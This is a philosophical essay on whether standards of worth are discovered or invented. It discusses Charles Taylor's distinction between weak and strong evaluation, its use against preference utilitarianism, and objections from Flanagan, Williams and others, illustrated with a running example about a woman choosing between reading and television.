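# Are standards of worth discovered or invented, and can actual preferences ground them?

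## The question and the terms it uses

People want some things more than others, and they also think some things more worthwhile than others. The two rankings often disagree. Suppose Helen, who has her evenings to herself, watches television on seven evenings in ten and reads on the other three. If a friend asks her which is the better way to spend an evening, she will say reading. She means that reading is more worthwhile, though on most evenings she doesn't enjoy it more. She also thinks a person can be wrong about this. At nineteen she ranked the two the other way round, and she now regards that as a mistake rather than a different taste.

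Philosophers often ask whether standards of worth, such as the ranking of reading above television, are discovered or invented. If this ranking is discovered, it would hold whatever Helen happened to want, and she found out about it at some point since she was nineteen. On the opposite view, people make such standards, out of their desires or through the activity of valuing things, and Helen can find out only what she and others have put there. The answer affects how to judge whether a life is going well. Preference utilitarians, for instance, measure how well off a person is by how far she gets what she prefers. If worth is just what people in fact prefer, Helen's seven evenings of television are well spent, but if it is something else, this measure leaves it out.

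### Desires, preferences and standards

A desire has a single object, such as watching the next episode or finishing a novel by Sunday. Philosophers often distinguish desires from beliefs by what a person has reason to change when the world doesn't match them. If Helen believes the library is open when it is shut, she should give up the belief. But if she wants it to be open, its being shut doesn't make her desire mistaken, and she may try to get the opening hours changed. Philosophers usually call this contrast direction of fit.

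The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". "Subjective" here means only that the evaluation belongs to somebody, so "Helen prefers television to reading" does not imply that television is better. Most philosophers take the things compared to be states of affairs rather than objects, because whether someone would rather have a load of wood or a load of bricks depends on whether she wants a fire or a wall. Helen likewise compares an evening of reading with an evening of watching television, not a book with a television set.

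A *de facto preference* is what a person in fact wants or would choose, whether or not it is worth wanting. On most evenings Helen's de facto preference is for television. The phrase "wants or would choose" leaves open whether a preference is a state of mind or a pattern of choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to states of mind. Most economists did not go that far, and his philosophical opponents insist that a preference is a state of mind while a choice is an action. The disagreement matters a good deal for what an observer could infer from Helen's behaviour, but less for the contrast with worth, because either way the preference is a fact about Helen that she may or may not approve of.

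A *standard of worth* is a measure by which options, desires or ways of life count as better or worse, and by which someone can judge a preference. One of Helen's standards might be that an evening that leaves her understanding something is better than one that only passes the time. Her liking for television can fall short of that standard. This definition leaves open where the measure comes from. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor's definition is narrower. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer 2018) quotes him on distinctions "not rendered valid by our own desires, inclinations, or choices", which stand independent of these and supply standards for judging them. Taylor calls judging by such distinctions strong evaluation. Someone who thinks that Helen made her own standards can accept the first definition and reject Taylor's.

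A person's standards are usually connected. Helen's view of reading is tied to her views about attention, about what an educated person is like, and perhaps about her mother, who read every night. An *evaluative framework* is a connected set of standards against which a person makes sense of her choices. Taylor also calls it a horizon, and he links it closely to identity. In a passage reproduced in In Due Course's *Charles Taylor*, he argues that a list of someone's physical features, origins and capacities cannot settle who she is, because her fundamental evaluations define that. According to *The political theory of strong evaluation* (2012), Taylor holds that such frameworks make it possible for people to reflect on their preferences as well as pursue them. A framework need not be a doctrine, though. A reviewer of Taylor in The New York Review of Books observes that most people's sense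 of what is valuable is not fully explicit and does not consist of formulated beliefs, so Helen may have a framework without being able to write it down.

### What makes a ranking stable

Decision theorists, who study what it is to choose consistently, ask much less of a ranking than Taylor does. X ≽ Y means "X is at least as good as Y in Helen's eyes". Her ranking at a given moment is *complete* if, for any two options, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (if both, she is indifferent between them), and *transitive* if X ≽ Z whenever X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z. Her ranking is *constant* if she ranks the options next year as she ranks them now. A stable ranking meets all three conditions.

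Completeness is a demanding requirement. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on preferences distinguishes several kinds of gap. Some have only one possible resolution, which the person reaches by learning more or thinking harder. Others she could resolve in several ways, with nothing to determine which. Others she cannot resolve at all, because she has no common basis for comparing the advantages of each option. The question of whether worth is discovered or invented also arises for a single person's preferences. If Helen has never compared reading with learning the piano, she may already rank them and only need to notice how, or she may have to make up her mind.

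The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap any stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can give her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, taking ten cents each time. She ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument needs two assumptions that not everyone accepts: that she can rank combinations of stamps and money, and that however much she has already paid, she will always pay some further sum for the next swap.

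Constancy is the condition that real people most obviously seem to break. But the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that unchanging preferences, together with changes in prices and income, can explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry lists several reasons for thinking that preferences do change. For example, wants vary with age and blood sugar, and it is hard to make sense of self-restraint unless a person's motives can change. Helen's choice of television on seven evenings and reading on three need not count against constancy. She may always prefer television when she is tired and reading when she isn't, and be tired on seven evenings in ten.

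Suppose that is so, and that Helen, tired one evening, can watch television, read or scroll through her phone. She wants television most, then the phone, then reading, but she ranks reading highest in worth, then television, then the phone. Both rankings are complete and transitive, and both could stay the same for twenty years. The other four possible orders without ties could also meet these conditions, and so could a ranking by electricity use. The conditions concern how the entries in a ranking fit together, not what the ranking measures. Logicians use the same formal apparatus for "Helen prefers X to Y" and the impersonal "X is better than Y", and the two relations do not seem to differ in structure.

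So Helen's preference for television could be perfectly stable whether television is the better choice or the worse one. Humeans, who follow David Hume in separating reason from passion, hold that we can rationally criticise a preference only for inconsistency or for resting on a false belief. If they are right, Helen may be mistaken about what television does to her sleep, but she cannot be mistaken in preferring television for its own sake.

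### Three questions in one phrase

The question of whether Helen's standard is discovered or invented can mean at least three things. It can be about history (how people came to hold such a standard), correctness (what, if anything, makes the standard right), or knowledge (how Helen becomes aware of it). People often confuse these questions, but an answer to one need not answer the others.

People invented chess, and its rules alone make a move legal or a position lost. Yet a player who finds a forced mate in five has discovered it, and an opponent who denies that it is there is wrong. Likewise, even if Helen is right that she *found out* about reading, that does not settle whether the standard would apply if nobody held it.

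The historical question calls for evidence about the past. Nobody could rank reading above television before there were televisions, and broader standards have histories too. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1985) points out that where children inherit their parents' work, the idea of a "career open to talents" might not even be comprehensible. He suggests that neither "discovered" nor "invented" describes well the history of the nearly universal prohibitions, such as those on murder, betrayal and gross cruelty. He calls them emergent, the outcome of long trial and error and of many unfinished conversations, and compares Hume's account of the ban on theft, which gained force slowly as people found out how inconvenient it was to break. Taylor (1994), summarising his major book in *Precis of Sources of the Self*, holds that people's understanding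 of their own agency varies over time. He can still maintain that the standards are independent of desire, because the date at which people came to believe something does not settle whether it is true.

The question of correctness is what would make Helen wrong if she went back to the view she held at nineteen. Walzer sets out the main answers. If people discover morality, it has authority because God made it or because it is objectively true. If they invent it, it has authority because anyone who followed the proper procedure, with enough distance from his own interests, would have invented the same morality. Walzer prefers interpretation, which means working out the meaning of a morality people already share. He thinks this morality binds them because it has made them the moral beings they are.

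According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes two kinds of realist by how they explain the relation between correct procedures and right answers. A substantive realist thinks that certain procedures for answering moral questions are correct because they track truths that exist independently of the procedures, whereas a procedural realist thinks that there are right answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. Applied to Helen's evenings, both positions allow that she can be mistaken, so that possibility does not decide between them. Most of the dispute over whether preferences can ground standards is about correctness in this sense.

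The question of knowledge is how Helen arrived at the standard. She may have picked it up at home, reasoned her way to it, read enough to see the point of reading, or come to understand it while trying to explain to a friend why her evenings bothered her. Arriving at a standard is easily mistaken for discovering something new. Walzer discusses Thomas Nagel, who steps back from every particular point of view and arrives at the objective principle that people should not be indifferent to the suffering of others. Walzer accepts the principle but says he already knew it. On his account, stepping back gives the philosopher a fresh look at principles that are part of ordinary life, but does not reveal a new moral world.

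### The possible answers

There are four main answers to the question about Helen's ranking, and some of them can be combined:

- Reading is more worthwhile than television whatever Helen or anyone else wants, and she has come to recognise this.
- The ranking is built out of desire, for instance out of her *second-order desires* (desires about her own desires, such as wanting not to want the television on) or her *idealised preferences* (what she would want with full information and clear reasoning).
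- Valuing makes the standard, so that reading is more worthwhile because this follows from the standpoint of someone who values things.
- Helen finds the standard only by putting it into words, and until she has done so there is no finished ranking in her mind for her to consult.

Someone could think that standards are valid independently of desire and that people grasp them only by articulating them. Taylor's position is close to this.

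*Realism* is the view that some standards of worth hold regardless of what anyone wants or thinks. *Constructivism* is the view that standards of worth are whatever follows from the standpoint of a valuing agent. *Expressivism* is the view that calling something worthwhile expresses an attitude rather than describing a fact.

Constructivists differ over how much depends on the particular agent. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes Sharon Street's version, on which something is a reason for a person if her judgement that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. Helen's reason to read would then depend on what else she values. Korsgaard appeals instead to what any rational agent must value. Philosophers also disagree about how to classify constructivism. John Rawls, whose 1980 lectures brought the term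 into moral theory, offered it as an alternative to both realism and anti-realism, but scholars debating Kant generally count it as anti-realist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on constructivism notes.

An expressivist about value thinks that when Helen says reading is more worthwhile, she is doing something closer to siding with reading than to reporting a fact about it. Taylor uses "expressivist" for a different doctrine, a theory of meaning that he defends in the philosophy of language.

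## Weighing wants and judging worth

Taylor first set out his account of strong evaluation in a 1976 paper, "Responsibility for Self", which he revised and republished as *What is Human Agency?* (1985). He started from Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order desire. Like Frankfurt, he thought that people differ from other animals in being able to evaluate their own desires, but he added that they do this in two different ways.

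In *weak evaluation*, a person weighs options only by how much she wants them. Suppose Helen has a free Saturday and would like both to swim and to see a film. She may work out which is more convenient, or make the two desires fit together by swimming in the morning. Meijer quotes the 1985 paper on both these kinds of weighing. Helen never asks whether either desire is a good one to have.

In *strong evaluation*, Helen judges options or desires by a worth that does not depend on her wanting them. Suppose a colleague gets the promotion she hoped for, and she catches herself looking forward to his first public mistake. She could easily help bring it about without giving up anything else she wants, but she decides against it because the wish is spiteful. Words such as "spiteful", "noble", "shallow" and "refined" belong to this second kind of evaluation, and she did not need them to plan her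 Saturday.

In Taylor's account, people can strongly evaluate motives, emotions, characters and whole ways of life, as well as desires. In the opening pages of *Sources of the Self* (1989), he uses the term for questions about dignity and what makes a life worthwhile, as well as about right and wrong. So Helen's ranking of reading above television can be a strong evaluation even though she wrongs nobody by watching it.

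The word "strong" is misleading because, as Arto Laitinen points out in *Strong Evaluations and Personal Identity* (2002), it does not refer to the force of a motive. A person can have a very strong desire that she disapproves of. On his account, a strong evaluation can be mistaken because it responds to a value that exists whether or not the person wants the thing, while a weak evaluation cannot be mistaken because the thing has value only because the person wants it.

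### If I stopped wanting it

We can distinguish weighing wants from judging worth by imagining that we no longer want something and asking whether it would still be worth wanting. In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), Taylor gives the example of planning to have a strawberry ice cream cone after lunch. If he stops wanting the cone, it is no longer worth having. But he says a person who stopped wanting a strongly evaluated goal would be "shown up as insensitive or brutish or morally perverse".

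Meijer compares the two cases using a man on a beach. If the man wanted vanilla yesterday and wants strawberry today, he has lost nothing and has no obligation to stick to yesterday's preference. But suppose he sees a child drowning and finds that he no longer cares. He can't dismiss this by saying that he doesn't feel like caring about drowning people today. The child is still just as worth saving, and the change looks like a fault in him.

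The test is what a person who wants something now thinks about no longer wanting it. Someone who had really stopped caring might notice nothing missing, just as Helen at nineteen saw nothing wrong with her low opinion of reading. If Helen says that she would have no reason to read once she stopped wanting to, reading is like vanilla to her. In fact she says that she would have become duller, so her evaluation is a strong one.

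Strength of desire cannot produce the difference between the beach man's desire to save the child and his desire for ice cream, even if the first is much stronger. If he acts on whichever desire is stronger, and saving the child scores nine out of ten and ice cream three, he swims. If the nine falls overnight to one, he eats his ice cream, and he has weighed his desires just as accurately as he did the day before. The same is true when his liking for vanilla falls from three to one and he buys strawberry. Starting with ninety instead of nine would not help, because a fall in the score changes what he has to weigh and is not an error in weighing it. To call the fall a change for the worse, he needs some measure other than the scores.

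The permanence of a desire doesn't show that we ought to act on it either. Taylor imagines being incurably addicted to smoking. He would have a strong desire that he could never lose, but that wouldn't show that he ought to smoke.

Another suggestion is that a desire sets a standard when a person uses it to judge her other desires. Paul Johnston, a critic of Taylor whom Meijer discusses, gives the example of someone who wants to be famous. She can approve of desires that help her become famous and disapprove of those that get in the way, so fame serves her as a standard. Johnston argues that this standard need not be independent of what she wants, since she may regard her ambition as a disposition that her upbringing happened to give her. That seems right, and the test gives the same result. If she thinks fame would be worth nothing to her once she stopped wanting it, she is evaluating weakly,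 even though the ambition organises her whole life.

Some feature of desire besides strength, permanence or influence might still explain how judging something worthwhile differs from merely wanting it. Most people who want ice cream want it only for as long as the desire lasts, whereas someone who wants drowning children saved usually wants them saved on every future day, including days when he feels nothing. That would explain why he objects in advance to becoming indifferent. But a football supporter may want her club to win the league in forty years, whether or not she still follows it, without thinking it would be a fault in her to lose interest. So when a desire covers times when we may no longer have it, we can object to losing it, but it isn't obvious that losing it would therefore be a fault. Expressivists, however, think that the right kind of attitude can account for that too.

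### The charge against utilitarianism

Classical utilitarians held that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, no matter whose it is. They are a main target of Taylor's *Sources of the Self*. As Meijer reconstructs the argument, Taylor accuses them of building ethics entirely out of the desires people actually have. People want pleasure, and the theory has no place for the idea that some goals are higher than others and that we ought to pursue them. Yet utilitarians also admire benevolence towards everyone and treat sympathy, in Taylor's words, as "something you ought to feel", not just a feeling many people happen to have.

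Suppose a landlord knows that his tenants are cold and doesn't mind. If sympathy is only one desire among others, he lacks something his neighbours have, just as some people lack a taste for vanilla. But a utilitarian thinks that he ought to care about his tenants, and that she would be a worse person if she stopped caring about people like them. By the test, her judgment is a strong evaluation. Taylor concludes that utilitarians rely on the distinction their theory excludes.

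He finds the same trouble in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*. Mill held that nobody can directly prove an ultimate end, but that some considerations can still persuade a reasonable person to accept one. He then argued that happiness is what people in fact desire. The standard objection, which goes back to G. E. Moore, is that something may be desired without being worth desiring. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor is more sympathetic to Mill. He agrees that one can't argue a person into an ultimate end she really rejects, and that it is sensible to start from what she already cares about. But he thinks the fact that people can't help wanting happiness doesn't establish its worth, any more than a smoker's craving establishes the worth of cigarettes. In his view, Mill needed to show that people's judgements of worth, once they have cleared up their confusions, already presuppose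 the value of happiness.

Taylor makes a similar complaint about Mill's "higher" pleasures. Mill ranked some pleasures above others because competent judges prefer them. Taylor objects that this supports a ranking of worth with just another fact about what people prefer.

A utilitarian can accept much of the charge. Her theory has two parts, an account of what is good for each person and a principle that everyone's good matters. She can base the first on de facto desires and treat the second as a strong evaluation. On this view, vanilla is good for the man on the beach just because he wants it, and his getting what he wants matters whether or not anybody else cares. This position is consistent. Taylor could still object that it contains too few strong evaluations, since the utilitarian can rank Helen's reading above her television only if Helen wants it more or if it does other people more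 good. But he would then be disagreeing with her about what is valuable, rather than accusing her of incoherence.

According to Taylor, utilitarianism originally appealed to people partly because it seemed to fit the world described by natural science, which contains desires but no goals that people ought to pursue. The concession weakens that appeal, because a utilitarian who admits that benevolence is such a goal can no longer say that she has constructed ethics from desires alone. She also needs to explain why benevolence should be the only exception.

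She could instead refuse the concession, perhaps by saying that people "ought" to feel sympathy only in the sense that sympathetic people bring about more happiness, so encouraging sympathy is useful. But she would still have to say why anyone should want more happiness in the world. If she answers that she happens to want it, she is consistent again, but she must also say that she would have no reason to care about the tenants if her concern for them faded. And she can tell the landlord only that she would like him to behave differently, or that he would get more of what he himself wants if he did.

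Few utilitarians would be comfortable with that answer, but it isn't contradictory. Meijer's summary, that a utilitarian ethics of this kind is incomprehensible as an ethical theory, is therefore too strong. Taylor's argument works against people who hold both that all worth comes from de facto desire and that benevolence binds those who don't desire it. He would expect some people to hold both views. Laitinen (2008), in *Human agents as strong evaluators*, explains that on Taylor's view people evaluate strongly even when their theories about themselves leave no room for it.

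### Flanagan's objections

The American philosopher Owen Flanagan criticised Taylor's distinction in *Self Expressions* (1996). He took it to divide people into strong evaluators, who overrule their desires on ethical grounds, and weak evaluators, who do so on other grounds. Flanagan argued that the line between the two is very hard to draw. Everyone scratches an itch, and, as Meijer quotes him, people who reflect ethically often plan their holidays on the same basis as people who don't. He thought it would be "excessively moralistic" to want them to plan them differently.

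Taylor's defenders answer that he was distinguishing two kinds of evaluation, not two types of person. Ruth Abbey, in *Charles Taylor* (2000), points out that he never claimed that every choice involves a sense of higher and lower. Meijer adds that the pure weak evaluator is a hypothetical figure. When Taylor calls the complete utilitarian an "impossibly shallow character", he is trying to show what a human being would lack without strong evaluation. DeSouza (1998), in *Content and Context in the Philosophy of Charles Taylor*, quotes him as saying that somebody who only weighed desires, in every context of life, would be a severely pathological case. On this reading, Helen can make both kinds of evaluation, which seems to be a sufficient answer to Flanagan's objection as he stated it.

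But the line between the evaluations themselves is not clear either. One of Taylor's own examples of weak evaluation is a choice between an exhilarating holiday in the north and a relaxing one in the south. Laitinen observes that exhilaration and relaxation are both worth having, whether or not the traveller thinks so. By contrast, nobody could see the point of spending two weeks wiggling one's toes in the mud of a nearby wasteland. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Laitinen describes the values of Taylor's two holidays as small values. He concludes that Taylor's weak evaluations are "a mixed bag", in which some preferences rest on mere desire and others on values of minor importance.

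The drowning child is still worth saving when someone has lost the desire to save it, and losing that desire is a fault. Rest may also still be worth having for someone who no longer wants it, but losing interest in a seaside holiday doesn't make anyone brutish. Laitinen holds that strong evaluations differ in kind from preferences based on desire, but only in degree from preferences based on small values. None of these writers gives a rule for how important a value must be before indifference to it counts against a person. Helen thinks she would be duller if she gave up reading, while a friend might say she had only changed her hobby. So Flanagan was right that the line is hard to draw, but for the wrong reason. The difficulty does not much help those who want to reduce worth to desire, since if Laitinen is right, even choosing a holiday involves more than wanting.

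Flanagan's second objection is that many decent people rarely evaluate strongly. His examples, as DeSouza reports them, include Groucho Marx, Lucille Ball, Paul Gauguin and Mick Jagger. Flanagan suggests that none of them lived a life centrally guided by ethical commitments. He also mentions Tolstoy's peasants, who live from day to day without putting their values into words. He thinks Taylor's picture of human agency is too intellectual.

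Nicholas Smith, in *Charles Taylor* (2002), replies that Flanagan construes moral concern too narrowly, since moral principles are only one way of expressing one sort of strong value. Taylor had said in 1985 that the language of strong evaluation can be aesthetic. DeSouza gives the example of a listener who can say why she prefers Bach to Liszt. He also connects strong evaluation with the capacity for shame and pride. A painter who scrapes down a canvas because it is facile is evaluating strongly, regardless of how he treats his family. As for the peasants, Taylor says that a person can act on a strong evaluation without having articulated it or critically reflected on it, as long as she senses that some desires or goals are higher than others.

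These replies deal with the examples, but Flanagan's reading of Taylor had some basis. In the 1985 paper Taylor described the strong evaluator as having an articulacy and depth that the simple weigher of desires lacks, which suggests a reflective type of person. Flanagan himself noticed that Taylor had changed the account by the time of *Sources of the Self*. The wider version also makes a weaker claim, since it is unsurprising that Mick Jagger thinks some performances better than others and would be ashamed of a bad one. How large a part such judgements play in most people's choices is an empirical question, and Flanagan and his critics offer only examples.

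The third objection, raised by Flanagan, is that if anybody who ranks her desires as better or worse is a strong evaluator, then so is a snob convinced of the superiority of her style, fashions or social class. Meijer accepts this, and even says that it is Taylor's point. But he denies that just any preference qualifies, because strong evaluation involves goods that are seen as incommensurably higher, and that people ought to desire even if they don't.

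That reply doesn't exclude the snob, who sees good tailoring in just this way. He thinks that if he stopped caring about the cut of a coat, he would have become coarse, and well-cut coats would be as fine as ever. By the test, then, he is a strong evaluator. Meijer could exclude him by requiring that the goods really have the higher worth. But then nobody could tell whether an evaluation was strong without first settling what is really worthwhile, and the test would be useless.

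It is simpler to accept that the snob is making a strong evaluation. If strong evaluations can be mistaken, as Laitinen says, then the snob's is a mistaken one, just as a false belief is still a belief. This fits Taylor's argument in a 2011 essay that strong evaluations are meant to track some reality and can be criticised for getting it wrong. The objection then fails as a counterexample, but it limits what we can conclude from the test. Helen would think herself duller without her books, and the snob would think himself coarser without his tailor. If only one of them is right, the reason must lie in something about books and coats, or about people, that the test does not identify.

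## The argument that standards come before choice

Helen and the snob disagree about what is worth caring about, but neither of them thinks of the standard as something they made up. Taylor thinks they could not have made it up. He gave several arguments for this between 1985 and 1991, which rest on five premises:

1. A person can be torn between two moral claims only if he did not create them by choosing them.
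2. Nobody can make something significant just by deciding or feeling that it is.
3. Choosing one's own way of life matters only if some issues already matter more than others.
4. If people had invented distinctions of worth from nothing, they would have invented the questions as well as the answers, and nobody can see his own moral life like that.
5. A person with no evaluative framework at all would be in an identity crisis.

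Taylor concludes that standards of worth must already exist when someone chooses. He never set out the premises as a single proof, and some are more convincing than others. The conclusion would not by itself establish realism, because a standard could exist before Helen chose anything and still have been invented by earlier people. Realism requires that the standard would hold whatever anyone had ever wanted.

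### The young man's dilemma

In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had asked him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student wanted to go to England and join the Free French forces, partly to avenge his brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But his mother lived alone with him, and he thought his leaving would plunge her into despair. Sartre thought no moral doctrine could settle the matter, and told him he was free and had to choose.

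In *What is Human Agency?*, Taylor uses the student to criticise the idea of radical choice, which he defines, in a passage Meijer quotes, as a choice "not grounded in any reasons". If the student's obligations to his mother and his country came from such choices, he could end the dilemma by declaring that his mother had no claim on him, and leave with a clear conscience. He could also make buying an ice cream an agonising dilemma. Taylor argues that since the student can do neither, the claims must have existed before he chose between them.

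One objection is that people can create claims that they can't later cancel. If Helen promises to feed a neighbour's cat, she can't cancel her obligation by changing her mind, though she could have refused to promise. So the fact that the student can't cancel his mother's claim doesn't show that he never created it. But Taylor can accept this example, since Helen's promise binds her only because people ought to keep promises, and she didn't create that standard by making one.

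The student's case adds little against someone who traces worth to desire rather than to choice. The student did not choose to love his mother, any more than the man on the beach chose to like vanilla, and he can't stop loving her at will. Two such desires could conflict without any standard of worth. Taylor could answer that the student, if he goes, will think he has let his mother down, and may still think so long after he has stopped missing her, whereas a man who misses dinner in order to sleep doesn't think he has let anyone down. That seems right, but it relies on the distinction between wanting something and judging it worthwhile, which Taylor needs to have established already.

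### Hairs, toes and lunch

In *The Ethics of Authenticity*, Taylor (1991) criticises what he calls soft relativism, the view that everyone has his own values and nobody should challenge anyone else's. He thinks it encourages people to assume that things are significant because someone deems them to be. A man may be the only person in the world with exactly 3,732 hairs on his head, but he can't define himself by that, though he could by playing Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata like nobody else. He also can't make wiggling his toes in warm mud the most significant action just by deciding that it is.

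Either claim would make sense with a special explanation. In some society 3,732 might be a sacred number, or mud might be the element of the world spirit, which people contact with their toes. But Taylor points out that such an explanation may be wrong, or someone may find a better one. So a person's feelings can't settle whether something is significant.

The example counts against the view that one person can decide what is significant, but people who ground worth in desire needn't hold that view. Nobody can decide to find a joke funny, but that doesn't show that jokes would be funny if nobody had ever laughed. A Humean can also explain why the toe-wiggler baffles us. We know roughly what people want, and someone who cared more about mud than about his children would be so unusual that we would suspect we had misunderstood him. If he believes in a world spirit that doesn't exist, Humeans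 can say that he is mistaken about the facts.

The harder case for Humeans is a man who gives no explanation and insists only that wiggling his toes is the most important thing anyone can do. A Humean could take him to mean that he wants to do it more than anything else, but we can understand that desire and still not understand him when he says it is important. So Taylor seems right that "important" doesn't mean "wanted by me". But he hasn't shown that a thing could be important if no human being had ever wanted anything like it.

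Taylor rejects the view that choosing a way of life is what makes it worthwhile. Some people defend homosexual relationships by arguing that all options are equally worthy if people choose them freely. If that were so, he says, a person's sexual orientation would matter no more than a preference for blonds or tall partners, which nobody bothers to criticise. The argument is meant to show that gay relationships have equal value, but it implies that they are trivial. He thinks their defenders should argue from what gay and straight lives are actually like.

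He makes the same point about choice in general. He allows that choosing one's own life may be important, as Mill held in *On Liberty*, but nobody can claim to be creating himself by having steak and fries for lunch instead of poutine. People who think choosing matters have to think it matters more on some questions, such as whom to marry, than on others. They also have to think it braver or nobler to shape their own lives than to go along with the crowd, and they don't suppose that their own decision made it so.

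This argument is more successful than the one about toes, because Taylor takes its main premise from his opponents. It has no force against people who don't care whether they choose their own lives. Taylor admits that he has shown only that some issue beyond the self must matter, not which one. His candidates include history, nature, the needs of other people, citizenship and God.

Someone who grounds worth in desire can also explain why marriage matters more than lunch, since far more of what a person wants depends on the marriage. That explanation covers most cases, but it does less well with a man so obsessed with a computer game that nearly everything he wants depends on his score. Even while he is playing, he may think that he has let something unimportant take over his life.

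### Questions and identities

In *Sources of the Self*, Taylor writes that to believe people entirely invented moral distinctions is to believe that "we invent the questions as well as the answers". The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, thought this brilliantly put. If Helen had invented the question of whether she is wasting her evenings, she could replace it with an easier one, such as which kind of evening uses less electricity. But answering that wouldn't resolve what was bothering her. Williams agreed that people can't see their own moral experience as invented in this way, unless it has lost its hold on them.

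As with chess, a person can get the answer wrong even if people invented the question. But a bored chess player can put the pieces away without having failed at anything, while Helen can't drop her question so easily, which is the point of Taylor's remark. That doesn't show that the question wasn't invented. Helen grew up among people who asked it, perhaps including a mother who read every night.

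Taylor also ties identity so closely to frameworks that he thinks a person with no framework at all would be in an identity crisis. Laitinen, in *Human agents as strong evaluators*, finds that the phrase may mislead, because some identity crises are not what Taylor has in mind. A man who has just retired may feel he no longer knows who he is, for example, but if he still thinks it shabby to cheat at cards, he has a framework. Taylor means someone to whom nothing seems better or worse than anything else. Laitinen agrees that such a person would be in crisis.

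Burleigh (2025), in *Ethics in a Realistic Spirit*, adds that other people would find it impossible to talk to her. She would see nothing better in telling the truth than in lying, and would tell the truth when she felt like it, so her listeners would have to work out each time whether she had a motive to lie. Burleigh concludes that language itself depends on strong evaluation. That conclusion seems too strong, because if she had a fixed and powerful dislike of lying, they could rely on what she said, although they couldn't accuse her of betraying her own standards if she lied.

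The argument from the identity crisis faces a similar difficulty, because someone with no lasting desires would be lost too. To show that people need standards, and not just lasting desires, Taylor would have to describe someone who has plenty of lasting desires but no standards, and is in crisis anyway. According to Meijer, Johnston thinks that a person who rejected ethics would still have preferences, and so could form intentions and make choices. Taylor says the agent in naturalist theories is a monster, but such an agent might still know perfectly well what it wanted.

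Even if everyone needs a framework, any framework might do. According to Burleigh, the German philosopher Ernst Tugendhat raised a similar worry. He accepted that people's identities depend on strong evaluations, but objected that Taylor had given no way to tell a good evaluative vocabulary from a bad one. A duellist who would rather die than accept an insult has a framework that tells him who he is, whether or not it is a good one. Tugendhat thought philosophers could establish only strong evaluations about obligation, truthfulness and rationality as objective, by deriving them from the procedures of rational argument. Responding to a similar theory of Jürgen Habermas's, Taylor argued that people who give such procedures this authority already have an ideal of the good life in which reason ranks high. If Taylor is right, Tugendhat has no neutral starting point, but Taylor's reply still gives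 no way to judge the duellist's framework.

### Putting a sense of worth into words

Taylor thinks people can correct their standards by putting them into words. He calls this articulation, and thinks it involves both discovery and invention. In *The Ethics of Authenticity*, he describes a person's own way of being human as something only she can "articulate and discover", and adds that in articulating it she also defines herself.

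Helen begins with a vague sense that something is wrong with her evenings. She tells her friend that television is a waste of time. That isn't quite right, because she doesn't feel she has wasted an evening when she spends it doing nothing in the garden. She then says that television never asks anything of her. This fits better, and it changes what she thinks. She notices that some of her novels ask nothing of her either, and that Tuesday's documentary did. Before she found the words she had no settled ranking of novels and documentaries, so she wasn't just reporting what was already in her mind. But she couldn't have said just anything, since "a waste of time" hadn't fit.

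An articulation can be wrong in several ways. It may not fit the person's reactions, as Helen's first attempt did not. It may rest on a false belief, like the belief in the world spirit. Or someone may come up with a better one, and since that is always possible, no account is final. Taylor's best account principle, which Burleigh discusses at length, is that people should adopt the account that makes most sense of their lives "across the whole range of both explanatory and life uses". The account should both explain what they do and be something they can live by.

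This gives Helen something to say to the snob. If he says that a well-cut coat shows respect for the people one meets, she can point out that he wears his best coats to make waiters nervous, and that he despises a cousin who turns up clean and neat in cheap clothes. A fear of looking poor would explain both. If he accepts that explanation, he may no longer admire the coats in the same way. If another snob had a more consistent story, she would have to find a different objection or admit that she had none.

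But if the words partly shape the sense of worth they describe, it is unclear what would make them accurate. Someone who tells himself often enough that he is a misunderstood genius may come to feel like one, and then his description will fit his feelings perfectly. Taylor therefore needs some check that doesn't change to suit the words. The snob's treatment of his cousin is one such check, and other people's objections are another. Taylor thinks people learn the languages in which they define themselves from those who matter to them, and continue the conversation with their parents inwardly after the parents have gone. These checks can expose a bad articulation, but they can't establish that even the best one is true of anything beyond the people who hold it.

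### Uphill

In The New York Review of Books, Williams accepted much of Taylor's account of moral experience, including the claim that people can't do without strong evaluation. But he complained that from this base Taylor "very rapidly moves uphill, metaphysically speaking". Taylor first says that people crave the good and wish to be rightly placed in relation to it. Two pages later he says they have a sense of something "incomparably higher", which he soon calls "infinitely valuable".

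Williams objected that many people, in antiquity and now, have lived successfully without any such sense. They have cared for things they knew to be finite and comparable in value to other things. Helen needs to think that reading is better than television, but she doesn't need to think that anything is infinitely valuable.

Williams also asked what follows if the higher condition people aspire to doesn't exist. He took from Ludwig Feuerbach, the nineteenth-century critic of religion, the principle that if religion is false, it ultimately explains nothing and itself needs explaining. Similarly, if there is no higher condition, the aspiration can't be what it seems to be, and we need another account of why people have it. Williams read Taylor as holding that the aspiration is not delusive even if there is no God, but that if there is a God, he satisfies it. Williams thought this position was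 unstable and that Taylor hadn't taken seriously enough Nietzsche's demand for an explanation of moral ideals that doesn't assume they are what they seem.

Burleigh replies that Taylor is telling the history of moral ideas from the inside, and that nobody can make sense of medieval moral thought without appealing to God. But a historian can use medieval people's belief in God to explain what they did without sharing that belief. She can then ask what explains the belief, as Williams wanted.

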